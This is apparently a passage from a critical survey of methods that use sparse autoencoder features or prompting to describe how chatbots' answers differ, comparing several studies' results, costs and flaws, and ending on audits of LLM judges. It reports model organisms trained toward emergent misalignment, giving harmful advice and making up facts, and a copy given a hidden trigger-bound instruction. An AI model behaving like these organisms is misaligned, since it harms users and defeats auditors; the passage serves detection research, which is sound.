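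Embeddings are also poor at representing whether an answer is correct. Movva and colleagues therefore removed prompts with objectively right answers, such as maths and coding questions, before running WIMHF. An analyst would need another method to find out whether raters reward correct answers on such questions.

#### The size of the dictionary

A dictionary of 32 features is very small for an SAE, so Movva and colleagues also tested one with 128. The share of features that were both well labelled and distinct from one another fell from 39% to 29%, averaged over seven datasets, and the AUC did not improve. They concluded that most of the additional features were redundant and kept 32 as the default.

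The number of useful features still roughly tripled, from about 13 (39% of 32) to about 37 (29% of 128). On Community Alignment it rose from 24 to 72. The extra 48 features may have value even though AUC stayed flat, because AUC hardly responds to differences that occur in few pairs, as with the headlines that mentioned photographs. Some may also describe differences that raters didn't care about, which would still help someone who wanted to know how the answers vary.

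Movva and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of dictionary size is a judgement call and suggest larger dictionaries for more varied data. Their comparison with ICAI doesn't help with that choice, because it used only ten features per dataset and so didn't measure how many of the real differences either method could find. An analyst looking for rare preferences would do better to start with 128 features and remove the duplicates than to rely on the default.

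## Comparing chatbots through their answers with sparse features

WIMHF learns a dictionary of 32 features from the data it analyzes, whereas Jiang and colleagues used a ready-made dictionary of 65,536 features to describe how chatbots' answers differ. Their method found larger differences than two prompting methods did, with between an eighth and about half as many tokens. But its hypotheses covered more of the data only when the task was to tell one chatbot apart from nine others. With two sets of answers, as in preference data, prompting did as well or slightly better.

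### From 65,536 features to ten hypotheses

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of language models, had trained the SAE on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it read a large collection of chatbot conversations. On average, 121 features are active on each token. With Llama as the reader, Jiang and colleagues counted a feature as present in an answer if it was active on at least one token. A feature's frequency is the share of a chatbot's answers in which it is present. To find what was distinctive about a target chatbot, they calculated for each feature i

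dᵢ = fᵢ(target) − max fᵢ(others)

where f is the frequency and the maximum is over the other chatbots. For example, if a feature is present in 60% of Grok-4's answers and in at most 15% of any other chatbot's, d is 45 points. With only two chatbots, d is just the difference between their frequencies.

This ranking is cruder than the lasso in HypotheSAEs. The lasso tends to keep one of several overlapping features, but here twenty features that respond to tables would all rank near the top. Many of the supplied labels are also inaccurate. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a new label for each of the top 200 features, after reading ten answers with the feature (with the active tokens marked) and ten without. Gemini then read the new labels, with examples, and combined them into at most ten hypotheses, ignoring any feature whose label didn't fit its example. So a language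 model makes the final choice in this method too, but only among differences that the researchers already counted across all the answers.

A language model served as the validator, reading each answer on its own and deciding whether it had the stated property. Jiang and colleagues called a hypothesis valid if the property was more than one percentage point more common in the expected set. That is a low bar, especially as they checked the hypotheses on the same answers that had produced them. If 10% of each chatbot's answers tend to have some property, and 1,000 answers are sampled from each, chance alone will produce a gap of more than one point in the expected direction over a fifth of the time. This problem affects differences of one or two points, but not differences of 20 or 40.

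### The prompting baselines

Both baselines adapt the method introduced in *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4o reads two chatbots' answers to five prompts at a time and lists the axes on which they differ, such as "formal to friendly". Two cheaper models then judge which answer in each pair is further along each axis. The researchers drop an axis if the two judges seldom agree or if it barely separates the chatbots. They then train a classifier to predict from the remaining axes which chatbot wrote which answer, and give GPT-4o the misclassified pairs so that it can propose new axes. HypoGeniC uses its pool of failures for the same purpose.

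This last step matters a great deal. When Dunlap and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, the classifier identified the chatbot 69% of the time after one round and 80% after three. A preset list of ten common axes, made without looking at the answers, reached 72%, so it did better than a single round.

Jiang and colleagues' baselines never return to the cases they failed to explain. They are weaker than VibeCheck in this respect, but they read far more data. Gemini 2.5 Flash goes through every prompt in turn and lists the differences between the answers, whereas VibeCheck's proposer sees answers to only 20 prompts per round. In the summarising version, Gemini condenses the differences in batches of 100 prompts and then writes at most ten hypotheses from the summaries. In the clustering version, the researchers embed the differences and sort them into ten clusters,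 and Gemini writes one hypothesis per cluster from the five differences nearest its centre.

### Differences the researchers already knew

Jiang and colleagues first tested the features on differences with known answers. They compared descriptions of films in a given genre with descriptions of other films, and ordinary chatbot answers with versions in 13 tones, such as casual or sarcastic. GPT-5 scored how well the labels of the five top-ranked features matched the genre or tone, with 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. The average score was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones.

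The appendix also reports a much simpler baseline, in which the researchers gave GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked for one sentence on the main difference. It scored 0.90 for genres and 0.78 for tones. On these easy problems, it did at least as well as 65,536 features, even though the scoring instructions favored the features by allowing the closest match to count when a text listed several items. The baseline is close to the approach missing from the HypotheSAEs experiments, in which a strong model reads many samples at once.

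The scores may underrate the features, though. For the "organized" tone, the top feature was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content, and it scored only 0.5. But the instruction for that tone told the chatbot to structure its answers as a list of frequently asked questions, so the feature did describe what the answers looked like. It was scored against the word "organized", which was just the researchers' name for that style.

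On the same tests, SAEs for the much smaller model Gemma 2 2B recovered more of the genres and tones with 65,000 features than with 16,000, but both versions recovered far fewer than the Llama dictionary did.

### Grok-4 and other chatbots

In the real comparisons, nobody knew the differences in advance. Jiang and colleagues compared each of Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts. They also compared LLaVA-Next, a model that handles images, with Vicuna 7B, the text model it was built from. Finally, they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 2,000 programming problems with a note that it was being evaluated, with a note that it was deployed in production, and with no note.

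The table gives the number of valid hypotheses and, in brackets, their average difference in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the full lists that Jiang and colleagues published.

| Comparison | Features | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 against nine others | 4 (32.9) | 3 (10.7) | 5 (14.7) |
| GPT-OSS-120B against nine others | 4 (22.4) | 5 (7.1) | 5 (16.6) |
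| Gemini 2.5 Pro against nine others | 2 (26.1) | 1 (7.6) | 1 (13.1) |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 4 (5.9) | 6 (3.7) | 4 (3.3) |
| Deployment note against none | 5 (16.0) | 8 (11.9) | 10 (10.0) |
| Evaluation note against none | 6 (18.6) | 9 (8.5) | 9 (13.8) |

The features had the highest average in every row. They showed, for instance, that Grok-4 asks for clarification more than the other models do. One prompt described eggs going in and out of a carton and then asked how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had not mentioned a basket, answered several readings of the question and asked for more context.

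But averages favour methods that report fewer hypotheses, because each additional small difference lowers the average. The features produced 25 valid hypotheses, against 32 for summarising and 34 for clustering. It is fairer to compare the largest difference each method found, and by that measure clustering was often close to the features. Clustering's top hypothesis for Grok-4, that answers end by inviting further interaction, had a difference of 46.1 points. The features' top hypothesis was much the same, with a difference of 46.3 points. For GPT-OSS-120B, the top hypothesis from both methods was heavy use of tables (34.6 and 38.1 points). Repetition also raises the features' average for Grok-4, because their second hypothesis, that answers ask for more details (45.6 points), overlaps with the first.

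The features had their clearest advantage on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They led to the hypothesis that its answers open with an affirmation such as "Of course!" or "Certainly!", which had a difference of 50.9 points. Clustering led to "conversational, engaging, and often reassuring or appreciative opening remarks", which had a difference of 13.1 points. Both hypotheses probably describe the same habit, but the more precise wording made the difference nearly four times as large, because many chatbots open in a friendly way and few of them do it with "Of course!".

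Some of the baselines' hypotheses were also worded in ways that made them hard to check. About two-thirds of the clustering hypotheses state that a response "consistently" does something, which describes a chatbot rather than a single answer. Zhong and colleagues had to rewrite hypotheses with the same fault in 2023. The validator also read the answers without their prompts, which makes it hard to confirm the summarising baseline's hypothesis that LLaVA-Next misinterprets problems but hardly affects a hypothesis about tables. Surface properties, which token-level features capture well, were therefore easier to validate.

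The score itself is also a problem because, as Kempf and colleagues point out, a difference in frequency mixes how often a property occurs with how reliably it identifies the chatbot. A property in 10% of one chatbot's answers and none of the other's identifies the chatbot every time it occurs. It scores 10 points, the same as a property in 90% of one's answers and 80% of the other's, which hardly helps to tell them apart.

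#### Why nine opponents favour features

Jiang and colleagues also report the verification rate, the share of a method's hypotheses that were valid. It was higher for the features in the three comparisons with nine other models and similar in the rest. The clustering baseline always forms ten clusters and so gives ten hypotheses. Judging by its lists, five were valid for Grok-4, five for GPT-OSS-120B and only one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. All ten were valid for the deployment notes and nine for the evaluation notes.

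Their explanation is that summaries and clusters lose too much detail to express what is unique to one model among ten. A bigger problem may be the baselines' first step, in which Gemini reads ten answers to a single prompt and lists what only the target's answer has. Grok-4 might be the only model to use a table for one prompt, even though GPT-OSS-120B uses far more tables overall. Gemini would then record tables as unique to Grok-4, and even careful summarising would not reveal the mistake. The features method avoids this problem by counting each model's tables over all the prompts before comparing the models. With only two chatbots, the error is much less likely, because differences that go in opposite directions on different prompts tend to cancel out.

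The results for coverage fit this explanation. In this study, coverage is the percentage of prompts for which at least one hypothesis is true of the target's answer and of no other model's. A single very common property can therefore produce high coverage, even if the method found few of the real differences. The features had higher coverage than prompting in all three comparisons with nine other models, and similar or slightly lower coverage in the three comparisons between two sets of answers. Jiang and colleagues conclude that prompting remains useful in these simpler cases, or when cost is not a concern. Comparing preferred with dispreferred answers is one of these simpler cases.

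### The token bill

The features' other advantage was cost. The table shows how many tokens each method needed to generate its hypotheses.

| Comparison | Features | Summarising | Clustering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, each against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| LLaVA-Next against Vicuna | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |
| Deployment and evaluation notes against none | 7.4 million | 15.4 million | 13.3 million |

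Prompting needed about twice as many tokens as the features method in the simpler comparisons and seven to eight times as many in the first row. The gap is wider there because Llama processed the ten models' answers only once, using 2.4 million tokens, and the researchers reused the stored features for all three targets. Labelling and summarising took another 1.1 million tokens, or about 0.4 million per target. The baselines processed all the answers again for each target, using more than 8 million tokens each time. With each of the ten models as a target in turn, the features method would have needed about 6 million tokens and the summarising baseline about 84 million.

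Stored features also allow comparisons that nobody planned when collecting the answers. Jiang and colleagues looked for features that became more frequent with every step from GPT-3.5 Turbo through three intermediate models to GPT-5. For example, the models increasingly acknowledged trade-offs and, starting with GPT-4.1, increasingly offered personalised follow-up help.

For a single comparison of two text sets, the saving is less impressive than it looks, partly because the baselines process the answers to every prompt, which a prompting method doesn't have to do. VibeCheck uses 60 prompts across its three rounds. Comparing LLaVA-Next with Vicuna on that many prompts would take roughly 0.1 million tokens, less than the 0.36 million used to label and summarise the features. Jiang and colleagues did not test how many differences this smaller version would miss, but Pope and colleagues found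 that ten answers per cluster were nearly as good as thirty.

Second, the token count leaves out validation. Reading all of LLaVA-Next's and Vicuna's answers once takes about 0.34 million tokens, so checking ten hypotheses against every answer takes at least 3.4 million. Adding this to each method's total reduces the features' advantage from about twofold to between 15% and 25%.

### Finding ten texts among a thousand

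Features should be most useful for patterns that a reader would overlook. Jiang and colleagues tested this by looking for unexpected correlations within a single corpus. They took 990 texts from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, code and documents, and added ten that combined two unrelated properties. The added texts were Croatian texts full of emojis in one version, explanations of the rules of baseball in slang in another, and conservative opinions on economics in an academic tone in a third.

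For every pair of features, the researchers calculated the normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(i, j) = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

Here p(i) is the share of texts that contain feature i, and p(i, j) is the share that contain both i and j. The score is 0 if the features occur together as often as chance would predict, and 1 if they only ever occur together. Even a rare pair can score 1, such as one whose features both appear in just ten texts. The researchers then kept high-scoring pairs whose labels had dissimilar meanings, which removed obvious pairs such as "dog" and "pet".

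This recovered all the planted correlations. As a baseline, the researchers gave a language model the same 1,000 texts and asked for up to ten correlations. They did this ten times, shuffling the texts between runs. The model found the planted correlations in some orders and missed them in others, even with random variation in its output turned off.

The baseline was erratic in a larger version of the test, where the model read 10,000 texts in ten batches of 1,000. When 1% of the texts were planted, it reported the link between baseball and slang in all ten batches, but the link between Croatian and emojis in only one. When 0.2% were planted, or about two texts per batch, it found one correlation in 40 opportunities.

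This is good evidence that a language model can overlook a rare pattern in texts it has just read, but weaker evidence that an analyst would find the pattern with features. The model could name only ten correlations per batch, and the Pile contains many stronger ones, such as code appearing in questions and answers about programming. The features method had no such limit, and the researchers picked out the relevant pairs using keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji". Someone who didn't know what to look for would have to read the whole list of candidates. The method also needs a suitable dictionary. The Gemma SAE with 16,000 features recovered none of the correlations, and none of its feature labels mentioned Croatian or Slavic languages.

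#### "I hope it is correct"

Jiang and colleagues searched 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, a chatbot that its developers trained from Llama 3.1 8B on a public collection of prompts and model answers. They found that features for mathematics, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the answer. They read the examples and saw that many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu 3's developers had generated these answers with another model, which they had told to include the phrase.

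The prompting baseline proposed 100 correlations for the same data but missed the one between maths and hope, which is hard to guess without counting how often the two occur together. Most of the baseline correlations that the researchers list are predictable, such as the one between translation requests and translations.

Jiang and colleagues then checked whether Tulu 3 had learned the habit. They wrote new problems that varied in whether they had several parts and whether they involved a character. Tulu 3 used the phrase mainly when a problem had both, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chatbot version of the same base model, never used it. Checking a prediction about new answers is a much better test of the finding than having a judge reread the old ones.

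### The limits of a borrowed dictionary

Jiang and colleagues ran the reader model through Goodfire's online service, which accepted at most 2,048 tokens at a time, so they analysed only shorter texts. Goodfire has since deprecated the service, according to a February 2026 update to its *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*. The SAE is still available to download, but analysts now have to run a 70-billion-parameter model themselves. Doing so removes the service's token limit, but nobody has shown that the method works on long texts such as the records of AI agents.

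Long texts would also worsen a weakness of using the maximum activation. If a feature is active by accident on one token in a thousand, it will be present in about 26% of 300-token answers and 45% of 600-token answers. Two chatbots whose answers differ in this way would show a 19-point difference on the feature because of length alone. The validator should reject most of the resulting hypotheses, but such features could still take up many of the 200 places in the ranking.

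Another problem is feature absorption, in which a general feature doesn't activate on cases that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for refusals might not activate on refusals to give medical advice because the dictionary has a separate feature for those. The general feature would then undercount refusals, and the specific one might be too rare to rank highly.

The dictionary also reflects its training data. Goodfire trained it entirely on chat conversations, so it suits comparisons of chatbots. When Goodfire trained SAEs for a smaller Llama model on ordinary web text, the features transferred less well to chat. Likewise, the chat dictionary probably works less well on court rulings or scientific abstracts. In a separate test, Jiang and colleagues used features to retrieve texts with a given property and found that the features did best on texts similar to the training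 data.

#### Missing features and safety audits

Of the 65,536 features, 4,015 (about 6%) have no label. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because Goodfire removed harmful features, but the post they cite is about the company's SAE for a smaller model. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) report that they removed about 3.5% of the 70B dictionary's features, or roughly 2,300, including "dead" features that were never active. The removal of harmful features can therefore explain at most a little over half of the missing labels, and perhaps much less.

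Even a few missing features matter if they are the ones an auditor needs. McGrath and colleagues write that most of the harmful features in their Llama models related to graphic descriptions of criminal content. Goodfire also lists explicit material and malicious behaviour among the things it filters out. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new chatbot is more willing than the old one to describe how to commit a crime. If the dictionary has no feature for such descriptions, the auditor could not tell from the output whether the feature was missing or the chatbots did not differ on it.

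Other features may fill part of the gap. A chatbot that complies with more harmful requests will also refuse fewer, and the dictionary still has features for refusals. The dictionary can also detect offensive language, since Jiang and colleagues used it to show that offensive comments on news sites tended to mention race, gender or religion. But the features did poorly in their retrieval test. When they searched the Pile for sexually explicit text, the features had an average precision of 0.06, where 1 would mean that every relevant text ranked above every irrelevant one, compared with 0.44 for a method that used ordinary embeddings. For angry or hostile language, the scores were 0.18 and 0.46. The removal of some features may be partly responsible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the features also scored far below embeddings on questions about programming (0.20 against 0.76).

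In the comparison of LLaVA-Next with Vicuna, the summarising baseline produced the only valid hypothesis about harmful requests, which was that the model sometimes tries to fulfil problematic requests or else refuses them on ethical grounds. The 1.1-point difference could easily be due to chance, and the hypothesis covers both complying and refusing, but it would still have helped an auditor decide where to look.

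Prompting can also miss differences. Dunlap and colleagues compared VibeCheck's findings with differences between ChatGPT's and people's answers that 200 annotators had helped identify. VibeCheck found most of them but missed that ChatGPT may make up facts. The researchers attribute this omission to a weakness in the proposer, which is also a GPT model. An auditor can at least replace the proposer with another company's model. Safety researchers can fill the gaps in the dictionary by asking Goodfire for the features it removed or by training an SAE on the answers they are auditing, as in WIMHF.

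## A later comparison that found simple prompting competitive

Jiang and colleagues' feature-based method beat prompting baselines that they had built themselves, so its lead might have come from weak baselines. In February 2026, Kempf and colleagues repeated the comparison with a better prompting pipeline. The pipeline did about as well as the feature-based method on most measures, and its hypotheses were usually more abstract. But on the only pair of ordinary chatbot releases they tested, the feature-based method produced more reliable hypotheses.

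### Three criteria for a good hypothesis

Kempf and colleagues argued that nobody had compared prompting and SAEs systematically and that the field had no agreed way to score the results. They proposed that a hypothesis should generalise to new prompts, be interesting if true, and describe behaviour at a suitable level of abstraction.

To measure generalisation, they showed Gemini 2.5 Flash a hypothesis, a prompt and both models' answers. Gemini picked the answer that fitted the hypothesis better, or neither. It did not know which model the hypothesis was about, and the order of the answers was random. A verdict is correct if Gemini picks the model that the hypothesis describes. Two measures follow:

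frequency f = (correct + incorrect verdicts) / all pairs

accuracy a = correct / (correct + incorrect verdicts)

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Jiang and colleagues had used a single score, the gap between two frequencies. With a judge that compares answers, the equivalent score is f(2a − 1). ICAI's ranking of principles and VibeCheck's separation score have the same form, and VibeCheck drops any axis that scores below 0.05.

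A single cut-off like that can remove an important finding. One hypothesis in the new study was that a model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". It applied to only 3.4% of the test pairs but identified the right model in every one of those pairs. Its combined score is 0.034, so VibeCheck's rule would have discarded it.

For the other two criteria, interest and abstraction, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4 each rated every hypothesis from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings. The interest rating measures how valuable the finding would be to a researcher or developer if true. On the abstraction scale, 1 means a pattern in single words or punctuation, and 5 means a broad tendency such as how a model handles uncertainty. A higher abstraction rating is not necessarily better, since a very abstract hypothesis can be hard to test.

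### A stronger prompting pipeline

The improved pipeline works as follows.

1. Gemini reads a prompt and the two answers to it, and notes how they differ. Each note states which model shows a property more strongly.
2. The program replaces "Model A" and "Model B" in the notes with the same placeholder, but keeps a record of the original names. Notes that A is wordier and notes that B is wordier can then fall into the same cluster.
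3. An embedding model converts the notes into embeddings, which the program compresses to 30 dimensions and clusters.
4. Gemini summarises each cluster as one short, testable hypothesis.
5. The recorded names decide which model the hypothesis describes. If fewer than 65% of a cluster's notes name the same model, the program drops the cluster.

The new pipeline fixes several weaknesses in the earlier clustering baseline. Jiang and colleagues had prompted for properties that one model's answer had and the other's lacked, and for cluster descriptions of traits "NOT in Model B at all". The new pipeline compares how strongly each model shows a property, which works better because few chatbot habits are exclusive to one model. It also uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds however many dense groups of points there are and leaves out stray points, whereas the baseline always formed ten clusters.

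The vote in step 5 is probably the most useful addition. If each model is wordier on half the prompts, Gemini will write many notes about wordiness, and a summary of them could easily present wordiness as a difference between the models. Counting how often each model is named shows that the notes cancel out, as counting does in the features route.

The 65% rule is weak for small clusters. If the model named in each note is random, a cluster of ten notes will pass about a third of the time, and a cluster of 100 will pass less than once in 200. The judge therefore still has to check the clusters that pass.

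### Changes to the features pipeline

Kempf and colleagues used the same reader model and dictionary of 65,536 features as the earlier study, but gave the reader the prompt as well as the answer. "Yes, you should do it" means something different after "Should I help my friend?" than after "Should I hurt my friend?" They then took each feature's highest activation over the answer's tokens only.

They also generated 40 hypotheses instead of ten, to match the prompting pipeline's output, and had Gemini reword them in the same format so that differences in style would not affect the ratings. A longer list is more likely to include a real difference, but the extra hypotheses have to come from weaker or narrower features, which probably lowers the average quality.

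### Three pairs of models

Each pair of models answered 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In two of the pairs, one model was a "model organism", which researchers had trained to have a particular flaw.

- **Qwen:** an ordinary model and a version with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly more widely.
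- **Gemma:** an ordinary model and a version trained to assume that the user is a woman.
- **Gemini:** the preview and stable releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose differences nobody had documented.

The judge first checked each hypothesis on the answers that had produced it, and the researchers dropped any hypothesis if the judge's verdicts contradicted its direction. The judge then scored the rest on answers to 500 new prompts. The earlier study did not test its hypotheses on new prompts.

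### What the comparison found

The table shows average scores. For frequency and interest, it gives the pair on which the methods differed most.

| Measure | Prompting | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen and Gemma | above 87% | above 87% |
| Accuracy, Gemini | 63.4% | 72.3% |
| Frequency, Gemma | 48.4% | 61.4% |
| Interest, Qwen | 2.24 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, Gemma | 4.17 | 2.71 |
| Abstraction, range over the three pairs | 3.8 to 4.3 | 2.4 to 3.5 |

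#### Accuracy and frequency

Both methods were very accurate on the model organisms, probably because training had changed these models in obvious ways. Such easy cases can't show much about which method is better. The two Gemini releases were harder to tell apart, and for them the hypotheses from learned features were nine points more accurate than those from prompting.

That gap is larger than it looks, because guessing already gives 50%. If two hypotheses apply equally often, one with 72.3% accuracy has about 1.7 times the combined score of one with 63.4%. So the features would probably have done better again on this pair under the combined score that Jiang and colleagues used.

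The difference in frequency on Gemma could easily be due to chance. The features' average covers only 15 hypotheses, and the frequencies of individual hypotheses had standard deviations of 24 to 31 points. This gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 13 to 17 points either side of the average. Kempf and colleagues also calculated their intervals from the variation between hypotheses. Such intervals are too narrow if several hypotheses describe the same behaviour, and they don't account for the study covering only three pairs of models.

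The pipeline was meant to produce 40 hypotheses, but the results for Gemma include only a small number, so the judge may have rejected more than half of the 40 in its first check. The averages leave out rejected hypotheses, so high accuracy doesn't show that a method proposes few false ones.

#### Interest

Both methods' hypotheses were rated only mildly interesting, with averages between 1.8 and 2.7. Small differences between these averages mean little because the ratings themselves are questionable. The hypothesis that the misaligned Qwen model gives harmful advice scored 2.67, while a hypothesis from the features scored 4.33 for saying that the model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. A safety auditor would care about the harmful advice and hardly at all about the connecting words.

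#### Abstraction

The methods differed most clearly in how abstract their hypotheses were, but part of that difference came from wording. For example, both methods found that the preview release of Gemini used more tables. Prompting produced the hypothesis that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", which scored 3.0 for abstraction. The learned features led to the hypothesis that it "uses more Markdown table syntax", specifically pipes and hyphens, which scored 1.33.

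The two hypotheses were almost equally accurate (96.5% and 95.7%) and applied to similar shares of the test pairs (11.4% and 9.2%). The researchers confirmed the difference by counting tables, which appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers and 0.7% of the stable release's. Someone reading a list of differences would probably prefer the first wording, while a developer who wanted to detect tables automatically might prefer the second.

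The rating scale also favours any property that can only be judged from a whole answer. The hypothesis that the misaligned Qwen model gives much shorter answers scored 4.0, even though a word count is enough to check it.

#### What each method missed

On Qwen, both methods found the harmful advice. The hypothesis from the learned features described advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against best practice, often presented as a simple or overconfident solution. This broader wording applied to 17.2% of the pairs, compared with 3.4% for the prompting hypothesis, and was nearly as accurate. Its combined score was therefore almost five times as high, although both hypotheses describe much the same behaviour.

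Only prompting found that the misaligned model's answers were shorter. This difference applied to 82.6% of the pairs, with an accuracy of 94.2%. Prompting was also the only method to report that the model made up facts. It isn't surprising that the features missed length, because they respond to individual tokens and length is a property of the whole answer. On Gemma, they did lead to a hypothesis about short answers, apparently because a feature responded to the end-of-text marker.

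The features picked up some details that prompting left out or stated less directly. On Qwen, they showed that the misaligned model recommended aggressive growth strategies in business and finance, although the hypothesis also included an irrelevant remark about pronouns. On Gemini, they showed that the preview used more mathematical notation. The researchers confirmed this by counting LaTeX equations, which appeared in 11.1% of the preview's answers and 5.2% of the stable release's.

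#### Cost

The improved pipeline doesn't reduce the number of tokens prompting uses, because Gemini still has to read both answers to all 1,000 prompts. The features therefore probably still use about half as many tokens as prompting when comparing two sets of answers.

For both methods, the judge evaluates up to ten hypotheses per request, so checking 40 hypotheses on 1,000 pairs takes 4,000 requests instead of 40,000. However, the judge's verdict on one hypothesis may influence its verdict on the next.

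### Searching for disagreements between predictions

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that uses neither an SAE nor notes on whole answers. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so two models can be compared at each position in the same text. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart their predictions are:

KL = Σ p(t) ln[p(t) / q(t)]

Here p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the two models give to token t. The researchers divided this by the sum of the models' entropies, which measure how unsure each model is:

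score = KL / (H₁ + H₂)

The division directs the search to places where both models are confident but disagree. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If one model gives the first token a probability of 99% and the other gives it 1%, the score is about 40. If the probabilities are 70% and 30%, the score is about 0.28.

The researchers had each model continue the text 20 times from the highest-scoring positions, then used a language model to look for differences between the continuations. Most of the differences were trivial. In one example, a Gemini release put double dollar signs around formulas, while the other release used single ones. In another, one used Markdown headings and the other used bold text.

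This method also needs access to token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Its results suggest that any search that works token by token, not just one using SAEs, will tend to find low-level differences in formatting and wording. An SAE trained on embeddings of whole texts, as in HypotheSAEs and WIMHF, might do better, but neither model-diffing study tested one.

### How both studies can be right

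The two studies' results agree more than their conclusions suggest. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, features had better coverage only in the comparisons with nine other chatbots. All three of the new comparisons were between two models, so they did not test this advantage.

Both studies also found that features produce specific hypotheses and prompting produces general ones. The earlier study counted this as an advantage of features, because specific hypotheses gave larger and cleaner differences in frequency. The new study scores abstraction separately, so general hypotheses can do well even if they are harder to verify. On the Gemini pair, each method scored higher on the measure that favors its kind of hypothesis.

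The better prompts and clustering probably also helped, but it is unclear how much, because the studies used different models, prompts, judges and numbers of hypotheses, and the features pipeline changed too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a similar disagreement about using SAE features to classify texts. One study found that SAEs outperformed a baseline that used only the model's activations on the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then showed that the apparent advantage was smaller against a stronger baseline that combined the activations on all tokens. According to the survey, this proves that the choice of baseline matters, but attributing the whole disagreement to it would require experiments with the same model, data, feature selection and classifier. Nobody has run the equivalent experiment for model diffing, such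 as testing the old and new prompting pipelines on the same answers.

Neither study settles which method finds more of the real differences between two sets of texts. The new criteria apply to one hypothesis at a time, so a method could score well by producing 40 versions of the same finding.

### The flaw that neither method found

Neither method found that the Gemma model assumed its user was a woman. Both instead found side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and repetition. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model made the assumption when asked questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?", so they checked whether the assumption also showed up in its answers to the WildChat prompts.

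Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to reveal an assumption about gender. For each of these, the researchers generated 200 answers from the trained model and 200 from the original. Fewer than 7% of each model's answers assumed a female user, and the difference between the models was not significant. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result.

The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco recommended modest clothing "especially for women", but it labeled only one of them as assuming a female user. The main problem, though, was that the prompts produced sets of answers that hardly differed on this property, so neither learned features nor direct prompting could find a difference.

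One solution is to let a language model choose the prompts. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent writes questions, compares the two models' answers and uses them to decide what to ask next. The researchers ran it 50 times per pair of models, with different starting prompts and at most ten turns per run. The agent found some very specific differences. For example, Gemini 3 Flash kept naming the heroes of its short stories "Elias Thorne", and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ended every response with an extra line break. Prompting therefore doesn't always lead to abstract hypotheses.

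Google DeepMind also ran the agent on two copies of the same model, where any reported difference is false. The agent reported few differences, and this is a cleaner check than the unlearned model that Pope and colleagues used. In another test, the researchers gave one copy a hidden instruction that applied only to certain prompts, such as answering in French when the prompt was under 30 words. The agent was better at identifying the behaviour than its trigger.

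The agent also missed Gemma's assumption about gender. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model organism, whose training had also changed it in more obvious ways. That explains why the agent looked elsewhere, but the wedding question shows that it could have found the assumption with a suitable prompt. The study didn't include an SAE method, so it is a follow-up to the comparison rather than a replication. Its approach also requires querying both models, which an analyst with only a fixed collection of preference pairs can't do.

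## Auditing language-model judges with embedding features

An LLM judge is in some ways easier to study than human raters, because an analyst can collect as many verdicts as the budget allows. The same judge can also rate every dataset, so one dictionary can serve several datasets. In March 2026, Wedgwood and colleagues used this approach to find out what three judges prefer and how they differ from people. Their SAE produced 18 readable features, but it predicted the judges' choices much less well than mostly unreadable features did.

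The audit covered 27,734 answer pairs from Community Alignment, Arena and PRISM, excluding prompts with an objectively correct answer. GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview version of Gemini 3 Flash chose the better answer in each pair. Each judge agreed with the human label in about 70% of pairs and with the other judges in about 82%.

### Readable features and predictive features

Wedgwood and colleagues compared five ways of extracting 32 features from OpenAI's embeddings. The simplest was WIMHF's SAE on answer differences. In a second version, they trained a dictionary of 128 features and used the lasso to select the 32 that best predicted a judge's choices. In a third, they replaced the SAE with principal component analysis (PCA).

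The other two methods were supervised, meaning they learned from the judge's choices. A small neural network took the embeddings of the prompt and an answer as input and scored the answer. Training adjusted the network so that the judge's chosen answer tended to score higher. The researchers applied either PCA or an SAE to the 32 numbers in the network's last hidden layer.

Labelling worked much as in WIMHF. GPT-5.1 described each feature from five pairs, and GPT-5-mini checked the description on 100 other pairs. A feature counted as interpretable if it passed a similar significance test, which would require a correlation of only about 0.3.

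| Method | Interpretable features, of 32 | AUC, GPT-5.1 | AUC, Claude | AUC, Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA on answer differences | 4 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| SAE on answer differences | 18 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Larger SAE with lasso | 7–17 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Supervised network with PCA | 0–4 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Supervised network with SAE | 4–6 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

Wedgwood and colleagues write that the supervised methods were up to 138% more predictive than the best unsupervised ones. This figure compares improvements over guessing, for GPT-5.1:

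(0.81 − 0.5) / (0.63 − 0.5) − 1 = 1.38

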